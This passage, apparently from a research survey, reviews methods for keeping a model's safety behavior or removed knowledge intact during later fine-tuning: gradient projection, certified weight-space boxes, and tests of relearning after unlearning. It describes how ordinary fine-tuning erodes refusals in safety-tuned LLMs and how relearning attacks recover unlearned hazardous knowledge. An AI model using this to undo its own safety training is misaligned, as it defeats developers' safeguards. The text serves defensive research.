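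The overlap score didn't track harmfulness in the LoRA runs. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, which makes the original Fisher matrix less relevant, or strengthens the curvature coupling. Computing the score requires the finished weight change, so a developer would have to fine-tune the model first, although the paper presents the score as a way to assess risk before deployment from the fine-tuning data and a precomputed Fisher matrix.

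The experiments didn't measure the curvature coupling γ or test whether damage grows as t⁴. A high overlap at the end of training could come from curvature or, equally, from gradients that overlapped with the sensitive subspace from the start. Springer and colleagues consider the necessary second-order calculation too computationally demanding to carry out.

A rough estimate of γ still looks feasible, because it requires only the product H_B g, not the whole Hessian. One could compute the new task's gradient at θ₀, move a short distance h along it, compute the gradient again and divide the difference between the two gradients by h. The average squared dot product of the result with the 100 safety gradients would then approximate γ², apart from the small contribution of the tail.

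### Do the sensitive directions rotate?

Guo and colleagues cite Springer and colleagues but instead attribute the loss of refusals to changes in the late layers. They measured a sharpening there, of uncertain size, which suggests that the sensitive geometry can change within 100 harmless examples. They also found that examples chosen for high or low gradient conflict with safety weakened refusals about as much as random ones did. By contrast, when Springer and colleagues fully fine-tuned a Llama model, instructions chosen by gradient matching did much more damage than random ones.

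*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) provides more direct evidence of rotation. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on medicine, law and programming in turn. Their method computes an empirical Fisher matrix on safety data, keeps the eigenvectors that account for 90 percent of its total (about eight per layer), and projects the new task's gradients away from them. After each subject, it recomputes the directions and merges them with the old ones.

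The average cosine between old and new directions was 0.91 after medicine, 0.89 after law and 0.87 after programming. From start to finish it was 0.82, compared with 0.006 for random subspaces. If 0.82 is typical, about a third of the squared length of each new sensitive direction lies outside the original one, where a fixed projection wouldn't block it. The table gives the results after all three subjects. The safety score combines refusals, truthfulness and lack of social bias.

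| Method | Safety score | New subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 59.2 |
| SafeAnchor, original directions only | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| SafeAnchor, directions updated after each subject | 85.2 | 61.4 |

Updating the directions added 5.1 points, but the version with fixed directions had already prevented most of the loss. SafeAnchor also includes a KL penalty on safety prompts and extra safety training when refusals fall too far, so the benefit doesn't come from the projection alone. With the updates but without these two additions, the score was 82.4.

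Safety still declined by about two points per subject, reaching 81.6 after two more subjects. Guo, Wu and Yiu suggest that changes to shared representations can affect safety indirectly despite the projection. The protected directions also stay fixed within each subject, and the method relaxes the projection in some layers. It projects gradients before the AdamW optimizer rescales them, and the rescaling can put part of the update back into the protected directions.

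Kim and colleagues provide further evidence that fixed protection can be useful. They build WSR-Tune's coordinates before fine-tuning and never update them. In a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, attacks succeeded 53.8 percent of the time on average after ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing half the weights in the original coordinates reduced this to 18.4 percent, and freezing only a tenth in WSR-Tune's coordinates reduced it to 14.7 percent.

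### The cost of keeping up

Recomputing the protected directions requires examples of the old behavior. This is easy for refusals, because a developer can keep a few hundred harmful prompts, but harder for everything else a model can do. In *Dynamic Orthogonal Continual Fine-Tuning for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgettings* (2025), Zhang, Wei and Sun try to update the directions without old data. They first show that the gradient for a given example turns steadily away from its original direction as Llama-2 is trained on a series of tasks.

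The method assumes that old and new tasks share most of their important directions. It extracts the main directions from each task's updates and adjusts them as new updates arrive, so training on the current task also refreshes the directions stored for earlier tasks. On two series of language tasks, LLaMA-7B reached average accuracies of 77.7 and 73.4 percent with this method, compared with 76.5 and 71.9 percent with O-LoRA, a similar method that keeps its directions fixed. The gain is small, and the assumption of shared directions may be least reliable for refusals, because ordinary fine-tuning data contain few requests that a model should refuse.

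Sun and colleagues varied how often OGPSA recomputes the directions that protect general abilities during safety training with DPO. They found that recomputing them more often doesn't improve everything, even when old data are available.

| Directions recomputed | Resisting harmful requests | Factual questions | General knowledge | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2 steps | 80.6 | 3.5 | 72.4 | 59.9 |
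| Every 5 steps | 72.6 | 3.4 | 72.8 | 63.4 |
| Every 10 steps | 65.0 | 2.9 | 72.9 | 61.9 |
| Never | 65.1 | 1.5 | 74.9 | 60.8 |
| No projection | 63.6 | 1.6 | 73.4 | 63.2 |

Accuracy on factual questions, which is closest to one of OGPSA's two reference abilities, rose when the directions were updated more often. General knowledge fell slightly, and was highest when the directions never changed. An updated projection follows the behavior that its reference examples measure, but other abilities can still decline.

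## Certified regions of weight space

A certified region is a set of weight settings, every one of which provably meets a stated requirement, such as 90 percent accuracy on the old task. It limits where the weights can end up, whereas projection lets them move any distance in the allowed directions. Later training can use any data and any algorithm, as long as the trainer moves the weights back whenever they leave the region.

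Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call such a region a locally invariant domain (LID). It is a connected set T that contains the original weights θ₀ and satisfies

E[φ(θ, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ in T

φ is a score that is lower for better outputs, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. E is the average over the old task's distribution of inputs x and correct answers y, and δ is the highest acceptable average. The set containing only θ₀ is an LID if the original network meets the requirement, but it rules out all learning. The practical problem is therefore to find a large one.

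The methods in this section use boxes, which give each weight its own interval. Moving the weights back into a box is simple, because any weight outside its interval moves to the nearest endpoint. This correction happens after the optimizer updates the weights, so an optimizer such as Adam can't undo it by rescaling the step.

### Interval bound propagation

A box contains infinitely many weight settings, so testing them one by one is impossible. Interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds the outputs for all of them by passing intervals through the network instead of single numbers. At each layer, it computes a lower and an upper bound on each activation.

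For example, suppose a classifier has one hidden unit, h = max(0, a·x), and two output scores, b·h for the right class and c·h for the wrong one. With x = 1, a = 2, b = 3 and c = 1, the scores are 6 and 2. Now let each weight move by up to 0.4 in either direction:

1. The weight a lies between 1.6 and 2.4, so h does too.
2. The weight b is at least 2.6, so the right score is at least 2.6 × 1.6 = 4.16.
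3. The weight c is at most 1.4, so the wrong score is at most 1.4 × 2.4 = 3.36.

Since 4.16 is greater than 3.36, the network classifies this input correctly for every setting in the box. If later training produces a = 2.7, b = 2.9 and c = 1.6, the projection changes them to 2.4, 2.9 and 1.4. The scores are then 6.96 and 3.36.

IBP never certifies a box that contains a failure, but it sometimes cannot certify a box that contains none. If each weight can move by 0.6, IBP computes a lowest right score of 3.36 and a highest wrong score of 4.16, so it cannot certify the box. The network is still correct throughout the box, because the right class wins whenever a is positive and b is greater than c. The bounds overlap because IBP uses a = 1.4 for the right score and a = 2.6 for the wrong score, although a can have only one value at a time. In this network, IBP certifies movements of less than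 0.5, while the true limit is 1.

An exact calculation would avoid this pessimism, but it is very hard in the worst case. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) proves that checking a whole box of weights is as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no real solution. This holds even for a single known input and for boxes that get narrower as the network grows. The problem is hard because weights multiply activations, and both are now unknown. Wurm's proof uses networks that reuse some weights, as convolutional layers do, and the question is open for networks that don't. IBP, by contrast, takes at most about four times as long as running the network once.

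### InterContiNet

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak et al., 2022) uses IBP to limit forgetting. Its method, InterContiNet, gives each weight a center and a radius, which together define a box in weight space. It first adjusts the centers by ordinary training. It then fixes the centers, starts with the largest allowed radii and shrinks them to reduce the worst-case loss, stopping when the worst-case accuracy reaches a chosen share of the network's ordinary accuracy. The box for the next task must fit inside the old one, so the earlier guarantees still hold.

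A certificate can guarantee much lower performance than a network actually keeps. In one test, the network reached 95.3 percent accuracy on its first task, classifying small images of clothing. Setting the share to 95 percent guaranteed that accuracy on that task would never fall below about 90.5 percent. Setting it to 5 percent lowered the guarantee to below 5 percent, but accuracy still stayed above 90 percent as the network learned the other tasks.

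The table shows average accuracy, in percent, after a network learned five tasks of two classes each. With a task label, the network chooses only between the current task's two classes. The distillation baseline uses only the new task's data.

| Test | EWC | Distillation | InterContiNet | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, with task label | 97.0 | 97.0 | 98.9 | 99.7 |
| Digits, no task label | 18.9 | 49.4 | 40.7 | 98.5 |
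| CIFAR-10, with task label | 67.3 | 93.0 | 72.6 | 93.1 |
| CIFAR-10, no task label | 11.8 | 13.9 | 19.1 | 82.7 |

InterContiNet did better than EWC in all four tests and also provided a guarantee. But distillation, which constrains outputs instead of weights, was 20 points better on CIFAR-10 with task labels.

InterContiNet's main weakness is that its intervals can collapse. Nothing in the second phase rewards a large box, so the radii would shrink to zero without the stopping rule. Each box also lies inside the previous one, so space lost on one task cannot be regained on later ones. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge the risk, but their network could still learn at the end of a sequence of 20 tasks. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found the method highly prone to collapse when they used it as a baseline. They attribute its instability to loose interval bounds, which they say require vanishingly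 small learning rates as networks grow. The learning rates published for InterContiNet range from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰.

### Searching for a large region

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues make the size of the box the objective and the old task's requirement a constraint. Their method searches for a box T with a high value of

size(T) + λ(δ − worst-case error over T)

The number λ sets the penalty for violating the requirement. The search is a primal-dual method that alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the ends of the intervals to increase this total. The second raises λ if the worst-case error is above δ and lowers it if the error is below δ. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the search uses the probability of the correct class instead. Once the search ends, a separate calculation certifies the box using actual accuracy.

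In the three-weight classifier, the more one weight can move, the less the others can. IBP allows b and c to move by up to 1 each if a stays at 2, but only by up to 0.5 each if a can also move by 0.5. Uncertainty in an early weight affects everything calculated after it, so the search gives early layers narrow intervals and later layers wide ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in a deep network this could leave the early layers effectively frozen.

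The largest box may not be the most useful one for learning the next task. In one run, the search kept finding larger boxes for 1,000 steps, but the boxes that allowed the best learning appeared early. The boxes seemed to grow mainly along weights that hardly affected the output, while the weights that mattered for the next task stayed nearly fixed. The method therefore saves several boxes during the search and certifies each one. The trainer can then project each proposed update into the nearest box or into the one that gives the lowest loss on the new data.

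### Several tasks and expected tasks

After each task, the method computes a new box and intersects it with the earlier ones. If the first box allows a weight between 1.6 and 2.4 and the second allows 2.2 to 2.8, later training must keep it between 2.2 and 2.4. The intersection is never empty, because training on the second task stayed inside the first box and the current weights lie in both. But it can only shrink as tasks accumulate.

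A trainer who keeps old examples can instead compute a new box around the current weights, with a separate requirement for each old task. This can restore some of the weights' room to change. On digit images without task labels, the method performed better with 15,000 stored images than A-GEM, which corrects updates that would raise the loss on stored examples.

A trainer who has some data from the next task can also reserve the room to move for the weights that task needs most. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimated how important each weight was to the next task and froze all but the most important ones. On a pair of digit tasks, without task labels, accuracy on the second task averaged 20 percent with an ordinary box and 73 percent when they froze the 82.5 percent of weights that mattered least to that task. Freezing 95 percent left too little room to learn, and accuracy fell to 7 percent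 or less. Without data from the second task, the best result was about 39 percent, from freezing the 5 percent of weights that mattered most to the first task. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 18 points even at the best setting.

If the trainer guesses the next task wrongly, the guarantee for the old task still holds, but the network has less room to learn the task that actually comes next.

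### The finite-sample margin

The definition of an LID refers to the average over all possible inputs from the old task, but a developer can only test a sample. Suppose the developer has N held-out examples. Each example scores 1 if IBP proves that every setting in the box classifies it correctly, and 0 otherwise. Hoeffding's inequality limits how much higher the sample's average score is likely to be than the true average. With confidence 1 − β, the margin is

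√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

For 1,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, the margin is √(2.996/2,000) = 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points. If the worst-case accuracy on the sample is 94 percent, the developer can guarantee about 90.1 percent. The margin is 12.2 points with 100 examples and 1.2 points with 10,000.

The margin doesn't depend on the number of weights or on later training, because each example's score covers the whole box. Even an adversary who has seen the 1,000 examples can't find a setting in the box that breaks the guarantee. The remaining 5 percent is the chance that the original sample was unrepresentative.

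A margin of 3.9 points is large for refusals. Even if IBP certified refusals for all 1,000 harmful requests in a sample, Hoeffding's inequality would only bound the model's compliance rate on such requests at 3.9 percent. An exact binomial calculation would lower that bound to 0.3 percent.

The margin is valid only if the developer chose the box without using the sample. If a search widens a box until accuracy on the sample reaches the limit, the box is suited to those examples, and accuracy on others may be lower. Choosing among several boxes causes a milder form of the same problem. In their language experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran the search for 700 steps and saved a box every 20 steps, for a total of 35. If a developer certified all 35 on the same 1,000 examples and then picked one, the margin would have to rise to √(ln(35/0.05)/2,000), or 5.7 points. This larger margin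 is still valid only if the search used other data.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for a held-out set, but their published algorithm uses one dataset both to train the network and to compute the region. Wołczyk and colleagues likewise compute InterContiNet's guarantee on training data. Such a guarantee holds for the examples used, but Hoeffding's margin doesn't extend it to new examples. A safer procedure would use one dataset to train the network, another to search for the box and a third to certify it.

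### Which networks received certificates

The largest network that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified in full was a digit classifier with two small convolutional layers and one ordinary layer. On digits without task labels, its average accuracy was competitive with the other methods. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to compute the region, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

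For CIFAR-10, they used an 18-layer ResNet. They trained the whole network on the first task, then froze everything except the final linear layer and certified a box for that layer alone. The method's accuracy was again competitive, but the accuracy it guaranteed was well below what it and the other methods actually reached.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran similar experiments on language, using embeddings, the vectors a language model computes to represent a text, from models by OpenAI, Voyage and others. They trained a linear layer on the embeddings to detect hate speech in one dataset, certified a box for its weights, and updated the layer on five other datasets. In a second experiment, they trained a classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones in English, then updated it on other languages. The certificates often guaranteed that the layer would keep much of its original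 accuracy, and accuracy on the new tasks was sometimes as good as an EWC baseline's. But the hate-speech test compared several embedding models with a baseline that used only one of them, so some of the differences may reflect the embeddings rather than the training method.

The language model stayed frozen in all the language experiments. The certificates cover a small classifier that takes the model's embeddings as input, not the text the model writes or the requests it refuses. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a developer could use certified regions to preserve a model's safety training when customers fine-tune it, but they didn't test this.

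A single linear layer is also an easy case for IBP. Its inputs are fixed and each class has its own weights, so the lowest right score and the highest wrong score can occur together, which makes the bound exact for each example. The bound on average accuracy can still be pessimistic, because the weights that make one example fail may not make another fail. Suppose some weight settings in the box misclassify only the first of two examples, others misclassify only the second, and none misclassify both. The true worst-case accuracy is then 50 percent, but IBP certifies 0 percent.

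### Why bounds loosen with depth and width

In deeper networks, IBP treats activations as independent even when they depend on the same earlier weights. Suppose a change in one early weight shifts n hidden units by 1 each, and the next layer adds or subtracts each shift at random. The shifts mostly cancel, leaving a total of about √n, but IBP allows for a total of n. With 10,000 units, the bound is about 100 times too large. If similar cancellation occurs in the next layer, the overestimates multiply.

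Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, studied the same effect for boxes of inputs instead of weights. They measured tightness, the true range of an output divided by the range that IBP calculates. For randomly initialized networks without ReLU or similar functions, they proved that tightness falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. Training a network for good interval bounds tightens them, but it also severely restricts the weights and lowers ordinary accuracy. More precise bounding methods exist, but they require more computation.

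Even with exact bounds, certifying all the weights of a large language model might leave very little room to learn, because large networks are sensitive to many small changes at once. If a layer has 4,096 inputs of size 1, moving each weight by 0.001 in the worst direction shifts each output by about 4.1. An update could do this, so a valid box has to exclude it.

Keeping a language model's weights in a box is easy if the box doesn't have to guarantee behavior. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, updated models that developers had released in compressed form, with each weight rounded to one of 16 levels. They let each weight move only as far as it could without rounding to a different level. This guarantees that anyone can recover the original file exactly from the updated model, which they checked for up to 24 billion weights. But they point out that the updated model computes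 a different function, so the original model's safety tests don't carry over.

They also measured how perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, varied inside the box. Randomly moving the weights a quarter of the way to the edges raised it only from 11.34 to 11.39. But projecting an update from a badly failed training run into the box gave a perplexity of about 2.1 million. Testing random settings would have made the box look safe, so a certificate has to cover every setting.

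A developer can avoid computing a region if the network's design guarantees the property for all weights. For instance, if a layer multiplies its input by eᵘ, where u is the trainable value, the output rises with the input whatever u is. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) proves a similar result for a more complex layer, which stays monotone throughout training with any optimizer, loss or dataset. Building a property like refusing harmful requests into a network's design seems much harder.

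### SafeAdapt for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation, or state. The network that chooses the actions is called a policy. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) computes a certified box for a policy so that the policy stays safe on its original task while learning a new one.

SafeAdapt needs a rule that identifies every action that could lead directly to an unsafe state. In Frozen Lake, a small grid world, the unsafe states are holes in the ice. SafeAdapt lists all the states in which at least one action is unsafe, then searches for a large box in weight space within which the policy chooses a safe action in every listed state. Because the list is complete, the method needs no margin for sampling error.

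The search uses the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions. If a state has m safe actions, this total must exceed m/(m + 1). With two safe actions, for example, it must exceed two-thirds. At least one safe action then has a probability above one-third, while the unsafe actions together have less than one-third, so the most likely action is safe.

Anisimov and colleagues trained a policy on one lake, then trained it further on another with holes in different places. The table shows averages over ten runs. A reward of 1 means the agent always reached the goal.

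| Method | Risky states with a safe choice, old lake | Safe episodes, old lake | Reward, old lake | Reward, new lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| No constraint | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

SafeAdapt kept the policy safe without reducing its reward on the new lake. On larger lakes, the policy remained perfectly safe on the old lake but did modestly worse on the new one at the largest size. The certificate covers only safety, so the agent can still get worse at the old task. In a second game, where the agent collects apples and avoids poisoned ones, the reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91 even though every choice remained safe.

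The guarantee holds only if there is a finite number of states and actions, every risky state has a safe action, the original policy meets the probability requirement, and the agent always takes its most likely action. If the agent instead sampled actions according to their probabilities, a policy that gave a safe action 51 percent could step into a hole almost half the time. The certificate applies only to the old task, so the policy could still learn to act unsafely on the new lake.

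### Certified probability floors

A region computed in advance has to allow for every update that might follow. Another approach is to check the outputs each time the network runs. *Reference-Tail Trust* (Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez, 2026) keeps the old network's weights frozen and lets a learned update change its internal activations. A checker then bounds how far these changes could move the final probabilities from the old network's. If the bound is too large, the system gives the old network's answer instead.

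The guarantee is a floor on the probability of every class c:

p_new(c) ≥ e^(−H) · p_old(c)

With H = 1, the setting in the main tests, a class can lose at most 63 percent of its old probability. If the old network gave the right answer a probability of 0.90, the updated one gives it at least 0.33. The predicted answer can still change, because in a two-class problem the other class could rise from 0.10 to 0.67. Ruling this out would require H to be below about 0.59.

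The main test used a network that predicts the subjects of research papers from their content and citations, with 4,096 papers classified per run. In addition to the floor, a second limit capped the average damage per run. The unchecked update increased the average loss by more than 0.002 in 159 of 2,048 runs. With the checker, this happened in 12 runs, and the average improvement was larger. The system fell back on the old network in seven runs. Each run took 1.42 times as long as with the old network alone.

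Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez's floor doesn't require a sample of old data, and it holds for unfamiliar inputs because the checker examines each input as it arrives. But the old network and the checker both have to remain in use. The floor is defined relative to the old network, so it protects that network's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

### What a certificate doesn't cover

A certificate for a region covers only the behavior its requirement specifies. A guarantee of 90 percent accuracy allows all the errors to fall on the same tenth of the inputs, such as comments written in one dialect. The developer could add a separate requirement for each group, but this would shrink the region and need enough held-out examples from every group.

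The guarantee also applies only to inputs from the distribution that supplied the sample. In the MNIST digits, for example, the corner pixels are always black (input 0). If the first layer has a separate weight for each pixel, the corner weights don't affect the output for any of these images, so a search that favors larger regions can widen their intervals without limit. The network could then give any answer for an image with a bright corner, even with weights inside the certified region. Gradient Projection Memory has the same weakness for inputs outside its stored activations.

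Finally, the guarantee holds only while whoever trains the model keeps the weights in the region. A company that fine-tunes its own model for customers can apply the projection itself. If it publishes each interval's endpoints, anyone who has the final weights can check whether they are still in the region. But people who download the model can train it without the projection, and checking the weights afterward can only detect this, not prevent it.

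## Relearning after unlearning

The constraints described so far protect behavior only if whoever trains the model applies them. In unlearning, a developer trains a model to lose something, such as private data or dangerous knowledge, and wants it to stay lost when other people train the model without any constraint. The developer controls only the weights it releases.

Unlearning usually involves a forget set of data to remove and a retain set of data the model should still know. The ideal result is a model retrained from scratch on the retain set alone. Retraining a large language model costs too much, so most methods modify the trained model instead. By 2024, several groups had found that these modifications often suppress knowledge without erasing it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 evaluation by Deeb and Roger in which leading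 methods allowed recovery rates above 88 percent.

### Why recovery always remains possible

Suppose unlearning changes a model's weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + D, and the developer releases the new weights. Subtracting D from the released weights restores the original model exactly, however the developer chose D and however large it is. No property of the released weights can prevent this, because anyone who has them can set them to any values.

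Outsiders normally don't know D, but they don't need to retrace it, because any weight setting that contains the knowledge will do. Training may find one by rerouting. The developer can therefore only make such a setting harder to find, by increasing the training steps, data or skill required.

Against someone who has the removed data, unlearning can at most make relearning as hard as learning the material for the first time. If a defense made a model harder to teach than that, they could switch to a model that was never trained on the data and teach that one instead.

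### Relearning tests

A relearning test fine-tunes an unlearned model for a fixed amount of time and measures how much of the removed knowledge returns. If the fine-tuning data include the tested facts, the result mixes recovered knowledge with newly taught knowledge. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by unlearning a set of facts, fine-tuning on 80 percent of them and testing the other 20 percent, which share as little information as possible with the rest.

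Even then, a higher score doesn't prove that the unlearning failed, since a model may infer some facts from others. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, deal with this by giving a retrained model exactly the same further training. They define leakage as

(rise in the unlearned model's score) − (rise in the retrained model's score)

If the unlearned model's score rises from 0.05 to 0.30 and the retrained model's rises from 0.06 to 0.16, the leakage is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15.

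Fazel and colleagues studied knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent each person, place or thing as a vector and use the vectors to rank possible facts. After unlearning, they trained the models as usual on other true facts, without trying to recover the deleted ones. With two recent unlearning methods, deleted facts still leaked back in every setting tested. To forget a fact, these methods move the vectors of the entities it mentions, which also damages other facts about those entities. Further training repairs the damage by moving the vectors back, which also restores the deleted fact. Fazel and colleagues' own method accounts for this repair during unlearning. It reduced leakage by 46 to 63 percent on one graph and 50 to 82 percent on another, compared with the better of the two earlier methods.

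The same effect occurs in neural networks. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and then applied unlearning methods to remove the influence of 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. They chose unusual pictures because a network can usually recognize a typical airplane without having trained on that picture, so relearning would reveal nothing. A network retrained without the 500 pictures classified just under half of them correctly, and several unlearning methods brought accuracy down to about the same level. After ten more passes through only the retained pictures, the unlearned networks' accuracy on the removed ones rose to nearly 100 percent, while the retrained network's accuracy stayed the same.

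Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one can also show that unlearning worked. *UNO* (2025) reports single-run tests of image generators. After brief relearning, every unlearned model produced less of the removed class than the retrained model did on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces.

Good results on ordinary tests don't guarantee resistance to relearning. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, report that their method beat its strongest competitors on average on three families of benchmarks and resisted reworded questions and jailbreaks, but that its performance degrades when someone fine-tunes the model on the removed data. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared 12 methods and found that those with similar forgetting scores could change a model's internal properties in very different ways.

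### Recovery over longer training

*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) measured how recovery grows with training time. It used TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, which makes it easy to train a comparison model that never saw the removed facts. The recovery score is higher when a model needs less of the start of a removed answer to reproduce the rest word for word. A model that needs the first 30 percent scores about 0.7.

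They tested three unlearning methods on a Llama model with one billion weights. RMU disrupts the model's internal activations on the removed text. NPO trains the model to treat the removed answers as undesirable. Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), their own method, sets to zero the 3 percent of feed-forward weights that matter much more for the removed text than for the retained text. They then fine-tuned each model on the removed and retained data together.

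| Passes through the data | Never trained on the removed data | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

With every method, the model recovered the knowledge after enough passes over the fine-tuning data, and the methods differed mainly in how quickly this happened. But that data contained the removed answers, so the comparison model also learned some of them and reached 0.365. The difference from that model is therefore a better measure of what unlearning left behind. After ten passes, the difference was 0.63 for RMU, 0.46 for NPO and 0.39 for FRP. FRP's slower recovery came with lower general ability before relearning, at 0.41 compared with 0.57 for NPO and 0.58 for RMU.

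The ranking also depended on the test. After one pass through either the removed or the retained data alone, RMU scored 0.04 and looked more durable than NPO, which scored 0.09 to 0.10. With both kinds of data, RMU's score was more than three times NPO's. Plain gradient descent recovered almost nothing from any model at the learning rate tried, so every method would have passed a test that used only that optimizer. Learning rates that were too low also recovered little, and rates that were too high damaged the models overall.

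A model can also have a low recovery score because it no longer works, and it may still contain the removed knowledge. Chen and colleagues tested gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set. It reduced general ability to zero and the recovery score to 0.033. One training pass through only the retained data then restored general ability to 0.596 and raised the recovery score to 0.392, while the comparison model had a recovery score of 0.059 after the same training.

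*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. After unlearning facts about five topics, a language model was fine-tuned on two of them and tested on the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. Recovery in this test was slow but had not clearly stopped.

### Does distance from the original model predict resistance?

Every method can fail eventually, so developers would like to predict how long one will last. Siddiqui and colleagues proposed basing this prediction on how far unlearning has moved the weights, measured by the length of D. In their image classifiers, the methods that moved the weights furthest generally resisted relearning best, and the most vulnerable methods had hardly moved them.

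Siddiqui and colleagues also tried a predictor called linear mode connectivity, which measures whether accuracy stays high along the straight line in weight space from the original network to the unlearned one. Accuracy dropped sharply partway along the line for the retrained network and for some of the more resistant methods, but not for vulnerable methods. However, one method that created a large drop without moving the weights far was less resistant than those that moved them further, so the researchers consider distance more reliable.

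They used this finding to develop new methods. One adds random noise to all the weights and then fine-tunes on the retained data. Another directly rewards distance from the original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than the existing methods, but the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new images.

Distance isn't sufficient by itself. In the two-weight network from the first section, the weights can move almost a thousand units without changing any output. Chen and colleagues showed a similar problem by adding random noise to a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. The noise moved the weights about as far as FRP did, but accuracy on questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge fell only from 58.3 to 56.2 percent. Judged by distance alone, this model would have seemed highly resistant, although it had unlearned almost nothing.

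### The forget-retain alignment gap

Chen and colleagues argue that it matters more which weights change. Suppose a network's output is w·x with w = (1, 1). The retained input is (1, 0), with the correct output 1, and the input to forget is (1, 1), which currently gives 2. Two edits of length 2 both reduce the second output to zero:

| Weights after unlearning | Output on retained input | Output on removed input | Removed output after fine-tuning on retained input |
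|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first edit changes a weight that affects the output on the retained example. Fine-tuning on that example restores the weight, and the forgotten output returns in full. The second edit changes a weight whose input is zero on the retained example, so its gradient is zero and fine-tuning does not change the weight.

The forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG) measures this difference without running a relearning test. For each weight, it calculates a forget importance,

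|weight| × (size of its input on removed text) / (size of its input on retained text)

and a retain importance, which inverts the ratio. FRAG is the cosine similarity between the squared weight changes and the forget importances, minus their similarity to the retain importances. It is high when unlearning has mainly changed weights that matter for the removed text and not for the retained text.

This reasoning covers only small changes and is weaker when the fine-tuning data include removed material. In the example, training on both inputs would restore (1, 1) after either edit. The reasoning also requires weights that the retained data hardly use. Fazel and colleagues point out that knowledge graphs have no such weights, because deleted facts share their vectors with retained facts.

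Chen and colleagues compared how well FRAG and distance predict recovery in 30 unlearned Llama models fine-tuned on removed and retained data together. They report a rank correlation with recovery of −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance, where −1 would be perfect prediction. Without the six models made with FRP, which follows the same principle as FRAG, the reported correlations are −0.74 and −0.10.

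However, the scores for individual models in the paper's appendix don't support the figure for FRAG. Recalculating from them without FRP gives −0.10 for distance, as reported, but only about −0.3 for FRAG, and rounding explains little of the discrepancy. FRAG also barely distinguishes between methods that change all the weights slightly, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. RMU was the most fragile method in these tests, but its FRAG scores were often no lower than NPO's.

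Comparing two pruning methods directly gives better evidence that placement matters. Selective pruning, an earlier method that removes whole neurons, moved the weights of the one-billion-weight model by 120 and left its general ability at 0.50. A light version of FRP moved them by 78 and left general ability at 0.52. After fine-tuning on retained data, the recovery score rose by 0.069 for selective pruning and 0.041 for FRP. FRP therefore resisted relearning better even though it moved the weights less, and it left the model's general ability no lower. Each result comes from a single run.

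These findings may be consistent with those of Siddiqui and colleagues, who compared small image classifiers and whose noise method fine-tunes on retained data after moving the weights, which repairs much of the damage. Distance may be informative among networks that have forgotten the same data and still work, but misleading when some edits are random or destructive. Linear mode connectivity transferred even less well. In 42 of the language models Chen and colleagues checked, the loss on the removed data showed no barrier along the straight line between the networks' weights, so this measure could not rank them.

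Measurements inside the unlearned model may also help predict relearning. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) scores how accessible removed facts remain before any relearning. Higher scores correlated with faster recovery (a rank correlation of −0.70 with the number of steps needed) and, less strongly, with greater recovery (0.35).

### Dominant and minor components

Xiao and colleagues examined a model's activations to find out why unlearning is fragile. They used principal component analysis, which is closely related to SVD, to rank directions by how much the activations vary along each. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along these components, and relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of that change. Relearning reversed much less of the change along the minor components.

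They explain this with a linearized model of training, like the one behind the guarantee for orthogonal gradient descent. If activations have variance σ² along a component, the share of the change that relearning reverses after T steps is about

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

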